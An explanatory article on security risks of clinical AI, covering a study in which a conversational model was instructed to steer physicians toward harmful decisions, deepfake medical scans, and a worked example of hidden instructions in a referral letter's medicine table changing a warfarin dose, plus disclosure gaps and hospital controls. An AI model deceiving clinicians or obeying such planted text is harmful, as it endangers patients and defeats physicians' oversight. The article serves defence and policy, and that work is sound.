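With most clinical AI systems, the physician who reads an output is responsible for catching errors in it. Clinicians at Groningen must review every AI-drafted discharge summary, and designs for agents often leave final approval to a clinician. This review protects patients only if physicians can tell when a system's output is misleading.

### A model with instructions to mislead

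*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice a manipulated system. The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight disciplines, and all had expertise in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for severe brain injuries, strokes and similar emergencies. They worked through anonymized cases from this field, making a series of diagnostic or treatment decisions with an AI model to consult.

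Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. In one, the researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards correct options, and in the other towards harmful ones. A consensus of experts determined which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Model instructed to help | Model instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
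| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages cover 2,485 decisions in which the model had a target, about 11 per physician. After statistical adjustment, the rate of harmful decisions differed by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians.

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 reported something unusual, but only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. A hospital that relied on such reports would have received some complaints about odd behaviour but almost none that suggested tampering.

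The preprint appeared on 7 October 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. The physicians in the study were not treating real patients, so they may have been less careful than they would be on a ward. All the cases came from one field. The experiment compared a misleading model with a helpful one, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without either.

The 49% is probably close to a worst case, because the model had explicit instructions to mislead and could keep arguing. An attacker would need control of the model or the vendor's instructions to reproduce that, and a sentence in a referral letter would probably have less influence. But a real attacker might mislead a physician on only one patient in a year, whereas the physicians in the experiment were steered repeatedly within a few cases, which should have made the manipulation easier to notice.

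### Forged and synthetic scans

A radiologist who opens a scan can still see disease that a faint pixel change has hidden from the model, but a convincing forgery could mislead the radiologist too.

Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that automatically adds lung cancers to CT scans, or removes them, before a radiologist opens the file. Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing about the forgeries, then another 20 after the researchers had told them about the attack. The forgeries misled them in most cases in the first round and still often did in the second. Three readers are a small sample, though, and image generators have improved a great deal since then.

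*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a larger test led by Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai in New York. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at X-rays from a collection of 264, half of them AI-generated. They first rated the images' technical quality without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%.

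The 41% detection rate before the warning and the 75% rate after it aren't directly comparable. The 41% seems to be the share of readers who noticed any fakes, while the 75% is the share of correct answers about individual images, and a reader could get half of those right by guessing. The warning probably helped, but by an unknown amount.

Newer generators make the task harder even for radiologists who know what to look for. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists caught 45% of the synthetic chest X-rays made with recent OpenAI and Google models. They caught 56% of those generated from a text description alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray from a person of the same sex and similar age. An intruder in a hospital's image archive would have plenty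 of real X-rays to start from, including earlier ones of the same patient.

The readers also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. If a hospital took 50,000 X-rays a year and someone forged ten of them, radiologists looking for forgeries would, at these rates, catch three or four and raise about 3,800 false alarms. Radiologists in ordinary practice would surely be less suspicious than readers asked to judge whether each image was synthetic, so they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more forgeries.

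Readers did no better with other kinds of scan. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* (2025), four expert readers had an average accuracy of about 48%, roughly the same as guessing. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two neuroradiologists recognised 19.3% of the synthetic MR images, but they also mistook 16.7% of the real ones for synthetic. The teams made the images to improve other models or to predict the texture of tumours, not to deceive radiologists.

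All these readers judged scans in a test, away from the patient. In a hospital, a radiologist may also have earlier scans and the findings of a colleague who has examined the patient. A forged cancer would usually lead to further tests before treatment, and these could expose it. A forged normal scan is more dangerous in this respect, because it gives nobody a reason to order another test.

### What clinicians expect to notice

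Many clinicians believe they would catch altered data by looking at the patient as a whole. For *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick* (2026), Thompson, Khalid and colleagues interviewed 12 US hospital clinicians, seven of them physicians, and then surveyed 303 clinicians in the US, the UK and Canada. The researchers asked about patient records, scanners, monitors and other equipment, not AI tools in particular.

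The survey respondents rated altered data as the most harmful kind of security failure and the least likely. The odds of a higher harm rating were about 49 times as great for altered data as for a privacy breach, and the odds of a higher likelihood rating were a fifth as great. Clinicians had well-known substitutes, such as paper charts, for use during system outages, but none mentioned any security control or training for altered data.

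Nine of the 12 interviewees trusted their clinical judgement to catch gross errors. They compare each result with the patient's history, the physical examination and other tests. The paper's title comes from a physician who would admit a patient who looked sick even if the scan was normal.

Some interviewees also thought a successful attack would take a rare mix of technical skill and medical knowledge. That view was more reasonable in 2024, when they gave their interviews. Tordjman's team has since made convincing X-rays with ChatGPT, and an attacker could probably get much of the medical knowledge from a language model too.

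The survey's results apply more to nurses than to physicians, since 162 respondents were nurses and only 57 were physicians. The researchers recruited them through an online panel that did not allow credential checks, so they tested respondents on basic life support and looked for inconsistent answers. The interviewees came almost entirely from the researchers' professional networks. In both the survey and the interviews, clinicians considered hypothetical failures, and the researchers did not test whether they could spot an altered value.

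Thompson and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which some clinicians coped with the effects of a hacked device but often failed to recognise the attack as the cause. The physicians in Barrit's experiment also had difficulty recognising an attack when they noticed something odd. They may also have had little chance to learn from real incidents, because hospitals don't always explain these to clinical staff. One nurse heard about an incident from a patient who worked in the hospital's IT department.

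Tampering also gets little attention in online discussions. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts about such concerns from 14 medical communities, written between January 2020 and March 2026. Human oversight came up in 31.6% of the posts and clinical safety in about 29%. Security vulnerabilities came up in 6.95%, and the security of AI agents and workflows in 0.24%, or about 16 posts.

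Reddit users are mostly anonymous, and these communities include patients and students, so the figures can't show what physicians think. They also measure only how often people write about a topic, and someone may worry about tampering without posting about it. A language model assigned most of the labels, although the researchers checked a sample and found few mistakes. The posts do show that people who discuss medical AI without a researcher's prompting often want a human to stay in charge, and some accept the technology only on that condition.

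### Why a careful reader can miss it

Physicians can probably rely on their clinical judgement to catch gross errors. Almost any physician would question a warfarin dose of 50 mg, but a mistaken dose of 5 mg would look normal because many patients take that amount.

Clinical judgement depends on having something to compare a value with. One physician in the Tufts interviews imagined a record that showed low potassium every day and said, "I have no way of independently verifying the potassium concentration in someone's blood." A physician would naturally give potassium, which can cause a fatal heart rhythm in a patient who doesn't need it. A repeat test might not help if an attacker can alter that result too.

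A physician can often check an AI tool's draft against another source, but he has to know which one to use. If he doubts the 5 mg in the draft and opens the altered referral letter, he finds 5 mg there too. The correct dose is in the ward's medication record.

A conversational model can also give reasons for its advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that experienced primary care physicians were much more resilient to an AI model's mistakes. They could check the model's explanation against what they already knew, while less experienced users were more likely to treat the explanation as evidence.

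That seems to conflict with Barrit and colleagues' finding of no clear benefit from experience. The kind of error may explain the difference. A model that makes an ordinary mistake hasn't been instructed to defend it, whereas the model in Barrit's experiment was steering the physician towards a chosen wrong answer. The tasks and the physicians also differed, so this is only a guess.

Physicians also come to trust a tool more with each correct answer, so checking its work feels less necessary. Suppose a physician signs 30 AI-drafted summaries a week, and an attacker has altered one in every 1,000. A physician who spends five minutes checking each draft against the record will find one altered draft every eight months or so, after an average of 83 hours of checking. Few physicians have time for that.

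Ordinary errors are much more common than manipulation, so checking a tool's output proves useful sooner in practice. But as vendors make their tools more accurate, physicians will find fewer errors and have less reason to keep checking. An attacker could therefore be more likely to go unnoticed in a more accurate tool.

### What review catches and what helps it

Physicians can spot crude forgeries but often miss better ones. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), 32 gastroenterologists recognised every image made with CycleGAN, an older method, but correctly classified only 22.7% of those made with diffusion, a newer one. Senior physicians did no better than residents. Tordjman says fake X-rays often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures, but later generators may not leave these signs.

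Physicians may resist bad advice better if they record their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. The Columbia researchers found that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were noticeably more likely to defer to it. A radiologist, for example, could write down a reading before seeing the model's. This takes extra time, and it works poorly for discharge summaries, because writing the summary first would defeat the purpose of the tool. A physician could still enter a few important items first, such as the warfarin dose.

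Nurses already use a partly independent check. Before giving a medicine, they scan its barcode and the patient's wristband with a scanner that is separate from the medication cabinet. If the cabinet has dispensed the wrong drug, the codes won't match. But the scanner compares the drug with the order, so it wouldn't catch a false order for 5 mg of warfarin.

A second AI system is a less dependable check. Tordjman's team asked four language models to identify the fake X-rays, and their accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on images made by ChatGPT and from 52% to 89% on synthetic chest X-rays. Even GPT-4o, which had made the ChatGPT images, missed some of them. For text, a second model given the same altered letter has no better information than the first.

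Comparison with a genuine image may help more. Wang and colleagues took synthetic X-rays that a reader had missed and showed each one next to a real X-ray with the same disease. Detection improved, but the readers now had to choose one image from each pair, so guessing alone would have found half of the fakes they had missed. They also knew that one image in each pair was fake, which a radiologist comparing a new scan with an old one would not know.

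Source links, like those Epic has added to its summaries, make it quicker to check a statement against its source note. They should help most with statements the model has invented, since the linked note won't support them. The evidence that they help against tampering seems to come from reasoning rather than trials. But if a false dose came from an altered letter, the link would take the physician to that letter, which would appear to confirm the dose.

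## Where information about weaknesses is lost

A physician who can't tell that a draft is wrong could still check the right line if someone had warned them how the tool fails. The model developer has tested its model, the vendor has tested the finished tool, and the hospital's security staff receive notices about software flaws. But this information has to pass through several companies and documents before it reaches the physician, and much of it can be lost on the way.

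### One flaw and seven documents

Suppose the developer of the model used in the discharge tool tests how often the model follows instructions hidden in documents. In 9,000 attempts, the instruction is in an ordinary paragraph, and the model follows it 90 times, or 1%. In another 1,000 attempts, the instruction is inside a table, in characters that software reads but a screen doesn't show, and the model follows it 120 times, or 12%. The overall rate for the 10,000 attempts is 2.1%.

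The 12% matters most for a discharge tool, because a referral letter may well list the patient's medicines in a table. But the developer publishes only the 2.1%, which is accurate, in the public safety report released with the model. A safety report covers a model that people use for thousands of purposes, so hospital letters get little space, if any. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has long chapters on whether the model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 217 pages and complained that he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also called the model's resistance to prompt injection world class, but a vendor would still need to know which kinds of document the testers had used.

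The vendor's engineers read the 2.1% figure and build the tool. Months later, one of them hides an instruction in a medicine table, and the tool produces a draft with the wrong warfarin dose. The vendor now knows about a flaw in its product and could describe it in several documents.

A software bill of materials lists the software components inside a product. It might include the model's name and version, but a hospital can't learn from these how the model treats hidden text. Hospitals also often request the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, a standard questionnaire, before they buy connected equipment. Its questions mostly concern logins, encryption, updates and logs, so the vendor could answer all of them honestly without mentioning the flaw. Since the form is for medical devices, the vendor of a drafting tool may never fill it in. The instructions for use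 include sound advice to review every draft before signing, but they don't direct physicians to the medicine table.

If the tool were a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably have published a short summary of its intended use and main performance tests. Device makers also give the FDA a longer, confidential security file. A tool that only drafts documents is probably not a device, so neither document would exist.

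The vendor could also issue a vulnerability notice, which names the product, the affected versions and the fix. Hospital security staff watch for these notices, but the vendor has no fix yet, so it delays issuing one.

Meanwhile the patient goes home with a summary that lists 5 mg instead of 3 mg, and two weeks later she has a serious bleed. A nurse files an incident report about a wrong dose in a physician-signed summary. The report doesn't mention the hidden text because nobody saw it. The maker of a medical device would have to tell the FDA about a serious injury the device may have caused, and the FDA publishes such reports in a searchable database. A report about the drafting tool may stay inside the hospital. The vendor's engineers, who could have connected it with the table flaw, never hear of it.

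| Document | Who can usually read it | What it leaves out in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety report | Anyone | The 12% rate in tables |
| Software bill of materials | Hospitals that obtain it; the FDA for many devices | How the model behaves |
| Security disclosure form | Hospitals that obtain it | Hidden instructions in letters |
| Instructions for use | Hospital staff | Why to check, and which lines |
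| Public FDA summary | Anyone, if the tool is a device | Most or all of the security testing |
| Vulnerability notice | Usually anyone, but mainly security staff | Which patients and medicines are at risk |
| Incident or adverse-event report | Hospital staff; anyone, for reports in the FDA's database | The hidden text behind the error |

Information about a tool's weaknesses can be lost without anyone lying. The developer reports an average, the vendor answers the questions on the form, and the nurse describes what she saw.

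### Suppliers behind the supplier

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry coalition, describes the same problem from the hospital's side in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026). According to the guide, health care organisations often can't see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source projects. They also struggle to verify a vendor's security or the integrity of its model. Many keep incomplete or outdated lists of their own vendors, and AI-specific risks such as leaks of training data "go unreported by vendors".

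Hospital staff wrote the guide with people from manufacturers, including Philips, BD and Boston Scientific, so its account of the problem reflects the views of both vendors and customers. But the guide's summary gives no figure for how often vendors stay silent, and some contributors work for companies that sell security services to hospitals.

Each extra supplier adds a place where a warning can stop. The hospital has a contract with the vendor, but usually not with the model developer that supplies the vendor. If the developer tells its direct customers about the 12%, the hospital depends on the vendor to pass it on. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) describes a real case with this structure. The security company Varonis found a critical flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google platform on which other companies build chatbots, including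 health care assistants. A hospital that had bought such an assistant might not have known that it ran on Dialogflow, and so might have read the news without realising it was affected.

A bill of materials helps most with flaws in ordinary components. In 2026 the start-up Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java, software that many other products contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised checking for copies "bundled with third-party applications", according to Hindustan Times' *US, South Korea issue urgent advisories*. Hospital teams then scanned their networks, medical devices and internet-facing applications for Java, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser says in UA.News' *US hospitals update Java over critical vulnerability*. With a current bill of materials for every product, they could have searched those lists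 first. They would also have needed a complete inventory of their products, which the council says many organisations don't have.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality

Vendors often refuse to describe how their tools work. In August 2022, the California attorney general began asking hospitals how they used commercial decision tools. The California Department of Justice (2026) reported in a letter to the federal government that many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how the vendor had built its model, and said important information was often behind "proprietary walls". The inquiry was about racial bias, but a hospital that can't learn how a model works to check it for bias can't do so to check its security either.

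Some secrecy is reasonable. If Epic published its summary instructions, a competitor could copy them, and an attacker could use them to write a hidden sentence that fits the prompt. But a vendor can tell a hospital that hidden text in tables sometimes changes a dose without revealing any of its instructions. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the result of a security test, even when it can justify withholding the design.

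A confidentiality agreement can also stop people who know about a flaw from warning others. Anthropic decided against a public release of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Instead, in spring 2026, it gave selected companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, private access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in important software first. *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that participants initially had to sign nondisclosure agreements, but that Anthropic later allowed them to share their findings with other organisations.

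Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, told the publication that health care appeared to be missing from the partner list. He wanted AI companies to include hospitals and the makers of hospital software. He said hospitals depend heavily on other companies' products and on old systems, can't easily take clinical systems offline, and in many cases can hardly afford advanced security tools.

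Early access would probably help hospitals less than it would help the companies that write their software. A hospital usually doesn't have the source code of its record system, so it can't repair flaws in it. It could look for weaknesses in its own network and in how it has connected its products, and it would hear earlier which updates to expect. UNC Health, a North Carolina hospital group, was already working with vendors that were preparing updates based on what the new models had found. If the aim is to fix flaws quickly, the strongest part of Edathumparampil's request concerns software vendors.

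A search for software flaws would also miss some weaknesses of a clinical AI system. It might reveal that the discharge tool lets one user open another user's patient records, but the table flaw would appear only if someone gave the tool hostile letters and checked the doses in its drafts.

### Waiting for a fix

People who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish the details only after a fix exists. This keeps attackers from learning about a weakness before it can be repaired, but it also leaves hospitals unaware of the risk until then.

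The wait can last months. Researchers at Noma Security found that instructions placed in shared documents, much like those in the referral letter, could make Google's Gemini Enterprise assistant leak company data. They reported the flaw to Google in June 2025, the day they discovered it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The flaw's entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), dates from 9 December, about six months later.

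News of a flaw can also take months to reach hospitals, even when attackers are already using it. *AHA warns of critical software vulnerability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a flaw in the update system of Notepad++, a free code editor. Attackers, probably working for a state, exploited it between June and November 2025. A federal agency published details on 2 February 2026, and the American Hospital Association notified its members three days later, so almost all of the delay came before the agency published.

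At the end of September 2026, Google announced that Gemini 4 Argon had found a critical flaw in health care software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had patched it, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Two days later, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) still didn't name the vendor.

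The discovery came through Scan for Good, a free programme in which the security company Wiz looks for weaknesses in public services and other important systems. *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026) describes the programme's general method. AI systems find a weakness, and researchers test it only enough to confirm it's real, then privately tell the affected organisation and help repair it. One example is an unnamed private hospital whose appointment website let an outsider take control of a server and see clinical information.

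Google may have had good reasons not to name the hospital software. If the flaw had not yet been fixed, naming the software would have helped attackers find it. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may have fixed it for every hospital at once, leaving security staff with nothing to install. But a security officer who read the announcement couldn't tell which of these was true, or whether her hospital used the software. The only public source for the severity of the flaw is Google's announcement, which also promoted the model.

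The security company AISLE (2026) reported 39 flaws in OpenEMR, a widely used open-source record system, and the volunteers and staff who maintain it patched all of them. Each flaw has a public advisory, so a clinic can look up which ones affect the version it runs. Attackers could have used some of them to read or rewrite patient data, which would include the notes that a discharge tool depends on. The advisories are a better guide than AISLE's report, because AISLE sells the product that found the flaws and describes 38 of them as critical in its headline, although only two received that rating.

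An open-source project has less to lose by publishing its weaknesses, because anyone can already read its code and see each repair. A commercial vendor may fear that publishing 39 advisories in a few months will make its product look worse than a rival product with none. Hospitals that compare products by the number of published flaws give vendors a reason not to disclose them.

### Weaknesses without a catalogue number

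Of the 39 OpenEMR flaws, 38 received CVE numbers, which come from a public catalogue that security staff and scanning software everywhere use. An entry usually identifies the product, the affected versions and the kind of flaw, so once the maker has fixed the code, a hospital can check whether it runs the fixed version.

The table flaw fits this scheme badly. The model follows the hidden instruction in 12% of attempts. Further training might reduce that to 3%, but it's hard to say whether that would count as a fix. The flaw also depends on the rest of the product. Another vendor could use the same model safely if its software removes invisible characters before the model reads a letter. A catalogue entry for the model would wrongly alarm that vendor's customers, while an entry for the discharge tool alone would miss other products with the same weakness.

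Developers also disagree about which weaknesses in a model need fixing. Google patched the Gemini Enterprise flaw. But in October 2025, press reports collected in the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) said that Google would not fix another weakness in Gemini, which let an attacker pass text to the model in invisible characters. One headline said that models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to be safe from it.

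A custom of keeping a weakness quiet until there's a fix doesn't work if the developer never plans one. In this case the weakness became public anyway, which was useful because a vendor that knows about invisible characters can delete them with a few lines of ordinary software. The vendor can fix some weaknesses of a model better than the developer can, but only if it knows about them.

A badly configured system may not get a catalogue number either. Luttwak and Nagli write that serious risks often come from a combination of settings, permissions and connections that look harmless one by one. One hospital's mistake doesn't affect other customers of the same product, so a general notice would make little sense, but others may still need to know about the consequences. They also describe an unnamed platform for AI training data on which an outsider could have read and changed customers' data.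 If a maker of image-reading models was among those customers, it would want to check its scans for planted labels. Because the public account doesn't name the platform, the maker would have to hear from the platform itself.

### Notices that stop at the IT department

Security staff receive far more notices than they can pass on, and installing a fix can temporarily take a clinical system offline. In TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses*, Stoddard Manikin, who is responsible for information security at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, describes a wide variety of systems from many vendors that must all run around the clock. His staff need to know what to repair first. A severity score helps, but it mostly measures what an attacker could read, change or shut down in a computer system, so a flaw that puts a plausible wrong dose in one draft out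 of thousands might get a modest score.

A security analyst who receives a notice that the model may follow hidden text in tables might not know that the tables list medicines, or that taking 5 mg of warfarin instead of 3 mg could cause a bleed. A pharmacist would see the danger at once but doesn't receive the notice.

Hospitals have ways to reach clinicians. UNC Health had begun to tell its clinical teams that maintenance might come at shorter notice than usual, because vendors would be releasing more fixes. Hospitals could use the same kind of message to tell clinicians what to check until a fix arrives.

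The way a hospital classifies a tool can also limit what its staff learn about it. In its guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests four levels of impact, from low to critical. It rates decision-support tools as medium if people review all the output, on the assumption that validation will catch the errors, and automated recommendations for medication doses as high. A discharge tool that copies a dose into a draft would probably count as medium. Yet most physicians in Barrit's experiment accepted a misleading model's harmful advice at least once. A hospital that relies on the medium rating may ask the vendor fewer questions about the errors that reviewers miss.

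### The federal rule on source attributes

Since the start of 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 has required some vendors to give customers basic facts about their AI tools. The rule is part of a certification programme for health record software run by ASTP/ONC, the main federal health IT agency. The rule's term for these facts is "source attributes", and many people call the result a model card or compare it to a nutrition label. Among other details, the card covers a tool's intended use, the patients and users it is for, its known risks, its training data and how it was tested on outside data.

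Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals in the US and about three-quarters of office-based physicians use certified software. The rule applies to tools that support decisions through predictions or recommendations. It's uncertain whether it covers a tool that only drafts a summary.

None of the attributes listed in the California Department of Justice's letter is a security test. A vendor could mention the table flaw under known risks, and a description of the training data might help a hospital judge how easily an outsider could have poisoned it. HTI-1 separately requires vendors to analyse the security and other risks of each predictive tool and to publish a summary of how they manage them. A general summary can be accurate without including any test results, so the rule gives hospitals some background but would not have revealed the 12%.

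In December 2025 ASTP/ONC proposed to drop the model card. The proposal, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The agency's overview, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists one revision that would "fully remove" the card. The overview still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule on 26 August 2026, and a proposal doesn't cancel the existing requirement.

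The agency gave four reasons. First, it argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes, and said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened them. Second, it said the expected savings and benefits might not appear. Healthcare Dive (2025) quotes its statement that it had no public evidence of better patient care as a result, "such as removing deficient or untested algorithms". Third, it cited fairness, because technology companies outside the programme can sell similar tools without a card. Fourth, it expected a lighter burden to encourage innovation.

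California replied that hospitals had told its investigators they wanted understandable information from vendors but couldn't obtain enough. It cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The state argued that if some clinicians find the cards hard to use, the agency should improve them. It rejected the fairness argument as a race to the lowest standard, and said that shared test results can speed up innovation. It also warned that hospitals will find it harder to meet their legal duties to avoid discrimination if they don't know how a tool works.

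The agency points to a lack of evidence that anyone uses the cards. California responds with evidence that people want them, which only partly answers the agency, because people can sincerely call information important in a survey and never open it. But the rule had been in force for less than a year when the agency made its proposal, so the absence of published results is weak evidence about whether the cards work. The agency also looked mainly at individual clinicians, while a hospital committee that reads the card once before buying a tool could protect every physician who uses it later.

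Losing the card would have a limited effect on security, because the card was never designed to report attacks. But HTI-5 would remove one of the few federal requirements that cover AI tools outside medical device law. It would also favour connections that let software "move beyond read-only interactions" with patient records, and would state that the agency's rules on access to health information cover autonomous AI systems. If ASTP/ONC adopts the whole proposal, AI tools could gain more access to records while their makers have to tell hospitals less about them.

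### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Attackers also read vulnerability notices. *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a May 2026 report by Quest Diagnostics and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share information about threats. The two organisations warned that AI could greatly shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. People with little security training had used Anthropic's Mythos model to produce working attacks overnight.

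Suppose 300 hospitals have to install a fix themselves and half of them need more than a week. If an attacker can turn the notice into a working attack in one night, 150 hospitals remain exposed for at least six days. This is a strong reason to withhold the details until hospitals have had time to install the fix. It is a weaker reason to keep a flaw secret indefinitely, because attackers with similar AI models may find it without any notice. Scott Dresen, head of information security at the Michigan hospital group Corewell Health, told Becker's that his organisation plans for such capabilities to become widely available.

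The risk also depends on where the software runs. If the discharge tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can delete invisible characters for all its customers on the same day and then publish what happened. No hospital has to install anything, so an announcement after the repair helps attackers little. Hospitals still need the information because they may want to check for altered letters that arrived before the repair.

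When no fix exists yet, a notice can leave out the method of attack. A hospital can protect the patient on warfarin if it knows that outside letters may change the doses in a draft, without knowing about the invisible characters or the exact sentence that worked. Even a vague warning would help an attacker a little, but the idea of hiding instructions in documents has been public for years. The vendor would have to weigh that small advantage against the number of drafts physicians will sign before the weakness is fixed.

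### What each reader needs

The federal agency is probably right that most physicians have no use for a list of technical attributes. They also wouldn't read 39 advisories about their record system. But they may still be able to use information about weaknesses if somebody turns it into something they can act on.

The vendor needs the most detail from the model developer. For the table flaw, it needs separate results for tables and paragraphs, the test documents, and notice of any model change that could alter the rates. The developer can share this privately with the companies that build on its model. A regulator that oversees the tool also needs the vendor's tests of the finished product, since the developer's tests don't cover the vendor's software.

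Hospital security staff need a notice that gives the product's name, the affected versions, the dates and a temporary measure, such as keeping outside letters away from the tool. They also need a way to search past letters for hidden characters. The notice should explain plainly what could go wrong for a patient, so that security staff know to call the pharmacy.

Two or three sentences on the screen where the physician signs the draft would be enough to warn him that the tool may copy wrong doses from outside letters until Friday, and that he should compare every medicine with the ward's medication record before signing. If this check takes two minutes per discharge, a hospital with 30 discharges a day spends an hour a day on it, which is bearable for a week but not as a permanent substitute for a repair.

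The vendor also needs reports from the hospital. A physician who finds a wrong dose should be able to report it with one click, and the software should save the draft, the letters it was based on and the version of the tool. An engineer could find the invisible text in the original letter within minutes, but if the vendor receives only the nurse's report of a wrong dose, the error looks like a slip by the physician who signed the draft.

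## Who can change, restrict or stop the tool

A hospital can know what is wrong with its discharge tool and still be unable to fix it. Suppose the vendor warns the hospital that the tool may follow instructions hidden in medicine tables. The hospital can't retrain the model or rewrite the vendor's software. It can stop using the tool, but then physicians have to write 30 summaries a day by hand, which takes seven and a half hours at 15 minutes each.

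### Six powers and who usually holds them

Only the model developer can retrain the model, and the vendor decides which version its product uses, as Epic does for the Groningen hospital. A vendor has good reason to keep that decision, because it can properly test one version for all its customers but not a different version for each. Duke built Scout itself, so it has more freedom but must also do all the testing.

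Whether a hospital can delay an update depends mostly on where the software runs. IT staff can usually choose when to install an update on the hospital's own computers. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, all customers normally move to the new version together, because keeping an old one running costs money. For a medical device, the maker may also have already agreed on some future changes with the FDA. Delay isn't always safer, since the update may fix the table flaw.

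The hospital can return to an earlier version only if the vendor has kept it and the developer still offers the old model. In its guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that developers can retire a model without the vendor having any say. Returning to an earlier version also brings back any flaws the update had fixed. The council recommends a shortened retest even if the hospital has already approved that version, because the systems around it may have changed.

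The logs are usually split between the hospital and the vendor. The hospital's record system logs who opened a chart and who signed a summary, while the prompt, including the passage from the referral letter, tends to be in the vendor's log. The vendor may not want to share that log because it also contains the vendor's secret instructions, but it could remove those and hand over the rest. Without the vendor's log, the hospital may be unable to show that a hidden sentence in the letter put 5 mg in the draft.

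A hospital can run a simple attack test without access to the model. It creates an invented patient in a test copy of its record system, adds a hostile letter and runs the tool. The vendor's licence may restrict such testing, however. Even the council's sample contract forbids the customer to reverse engineer the product or try to extract the model. Adding a hostile letter does neither, but trying to make the tool reveal its hidden instructions, as Duke's testers did with Scout, might breach those terms. The hospital should get written permission from the vendor that lists the tests.

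Disconnecting the tool, by cancelling its login, blocking its network connection or removing the button, is the one power a hospital nearly always has. The council also recommends planning milder steps to try before a shutdown: first limiting the number of requests, then restricting what goes in or comes out, then removing some capabilities. The hospital could respond to the table flaw by keeping outside letters away from the tool or leaving the medicine list out of the draft. Physicians would keep most of the time the tool saves them, but either step is possible only if the vendor has built a setting for it.

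### A new model overnight

If the developer retires the model behind the discharge tool, and the vendor's software switches automatically to the successor, the button will look the same. The vendor's instructions will also be the same, even though the vendor wrote and tested them for a different model.

The hospital should first look for ordinary errors that the new version has introduced. The new model may be better on average but still misread doses that the old one copied correctly, or refuse notes that the old one accepted. The hospital could keep 100 past discharges for which a pharmacist has confirmed the medicine list, run them through the new version and check the drafts. At ten minutes each, this takes about 17 hours.

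The attack tests also need repeating, because a defence that works with one model can fail with another. If the hospital tries 100 hostile letters and none changes a dose, the weakness may remain, since a tool that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 tests about one time in 20 (0.97^100). Such tests also can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. For that, the vendor has to ask the developer where the new model and its training data came from.

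Security staff should then confirm that the tool still opens only the current patient's record. The council warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults. Links from the draft to the source notes also need a quick check.

The guide's chart of responsibilities assigns the testing of an update to the IT team and the department that runs the tool. The chief information officer and that department are accountable for it. Security staff, clinical leaders and the vendor advise, and compliance staff are informed. The chart doesn't list the physicians who sign the drafts or the pharmacists who know which errors are dangerous. Until the tests are finished, the screen could show physicians a one-line notice that the model has changed.

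None of this happens if the vendor doesn't mention the change. A hospital could check for unannounced changes by running the same ten invented patient cases through the tool every morning. A language model's wording varies from run to run, so the checking software should compare doses and diagnoses instead of sentences. This would reveal a large change in the tool's behaviour but could easily miss a small one.

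### The council's phases and impact levels

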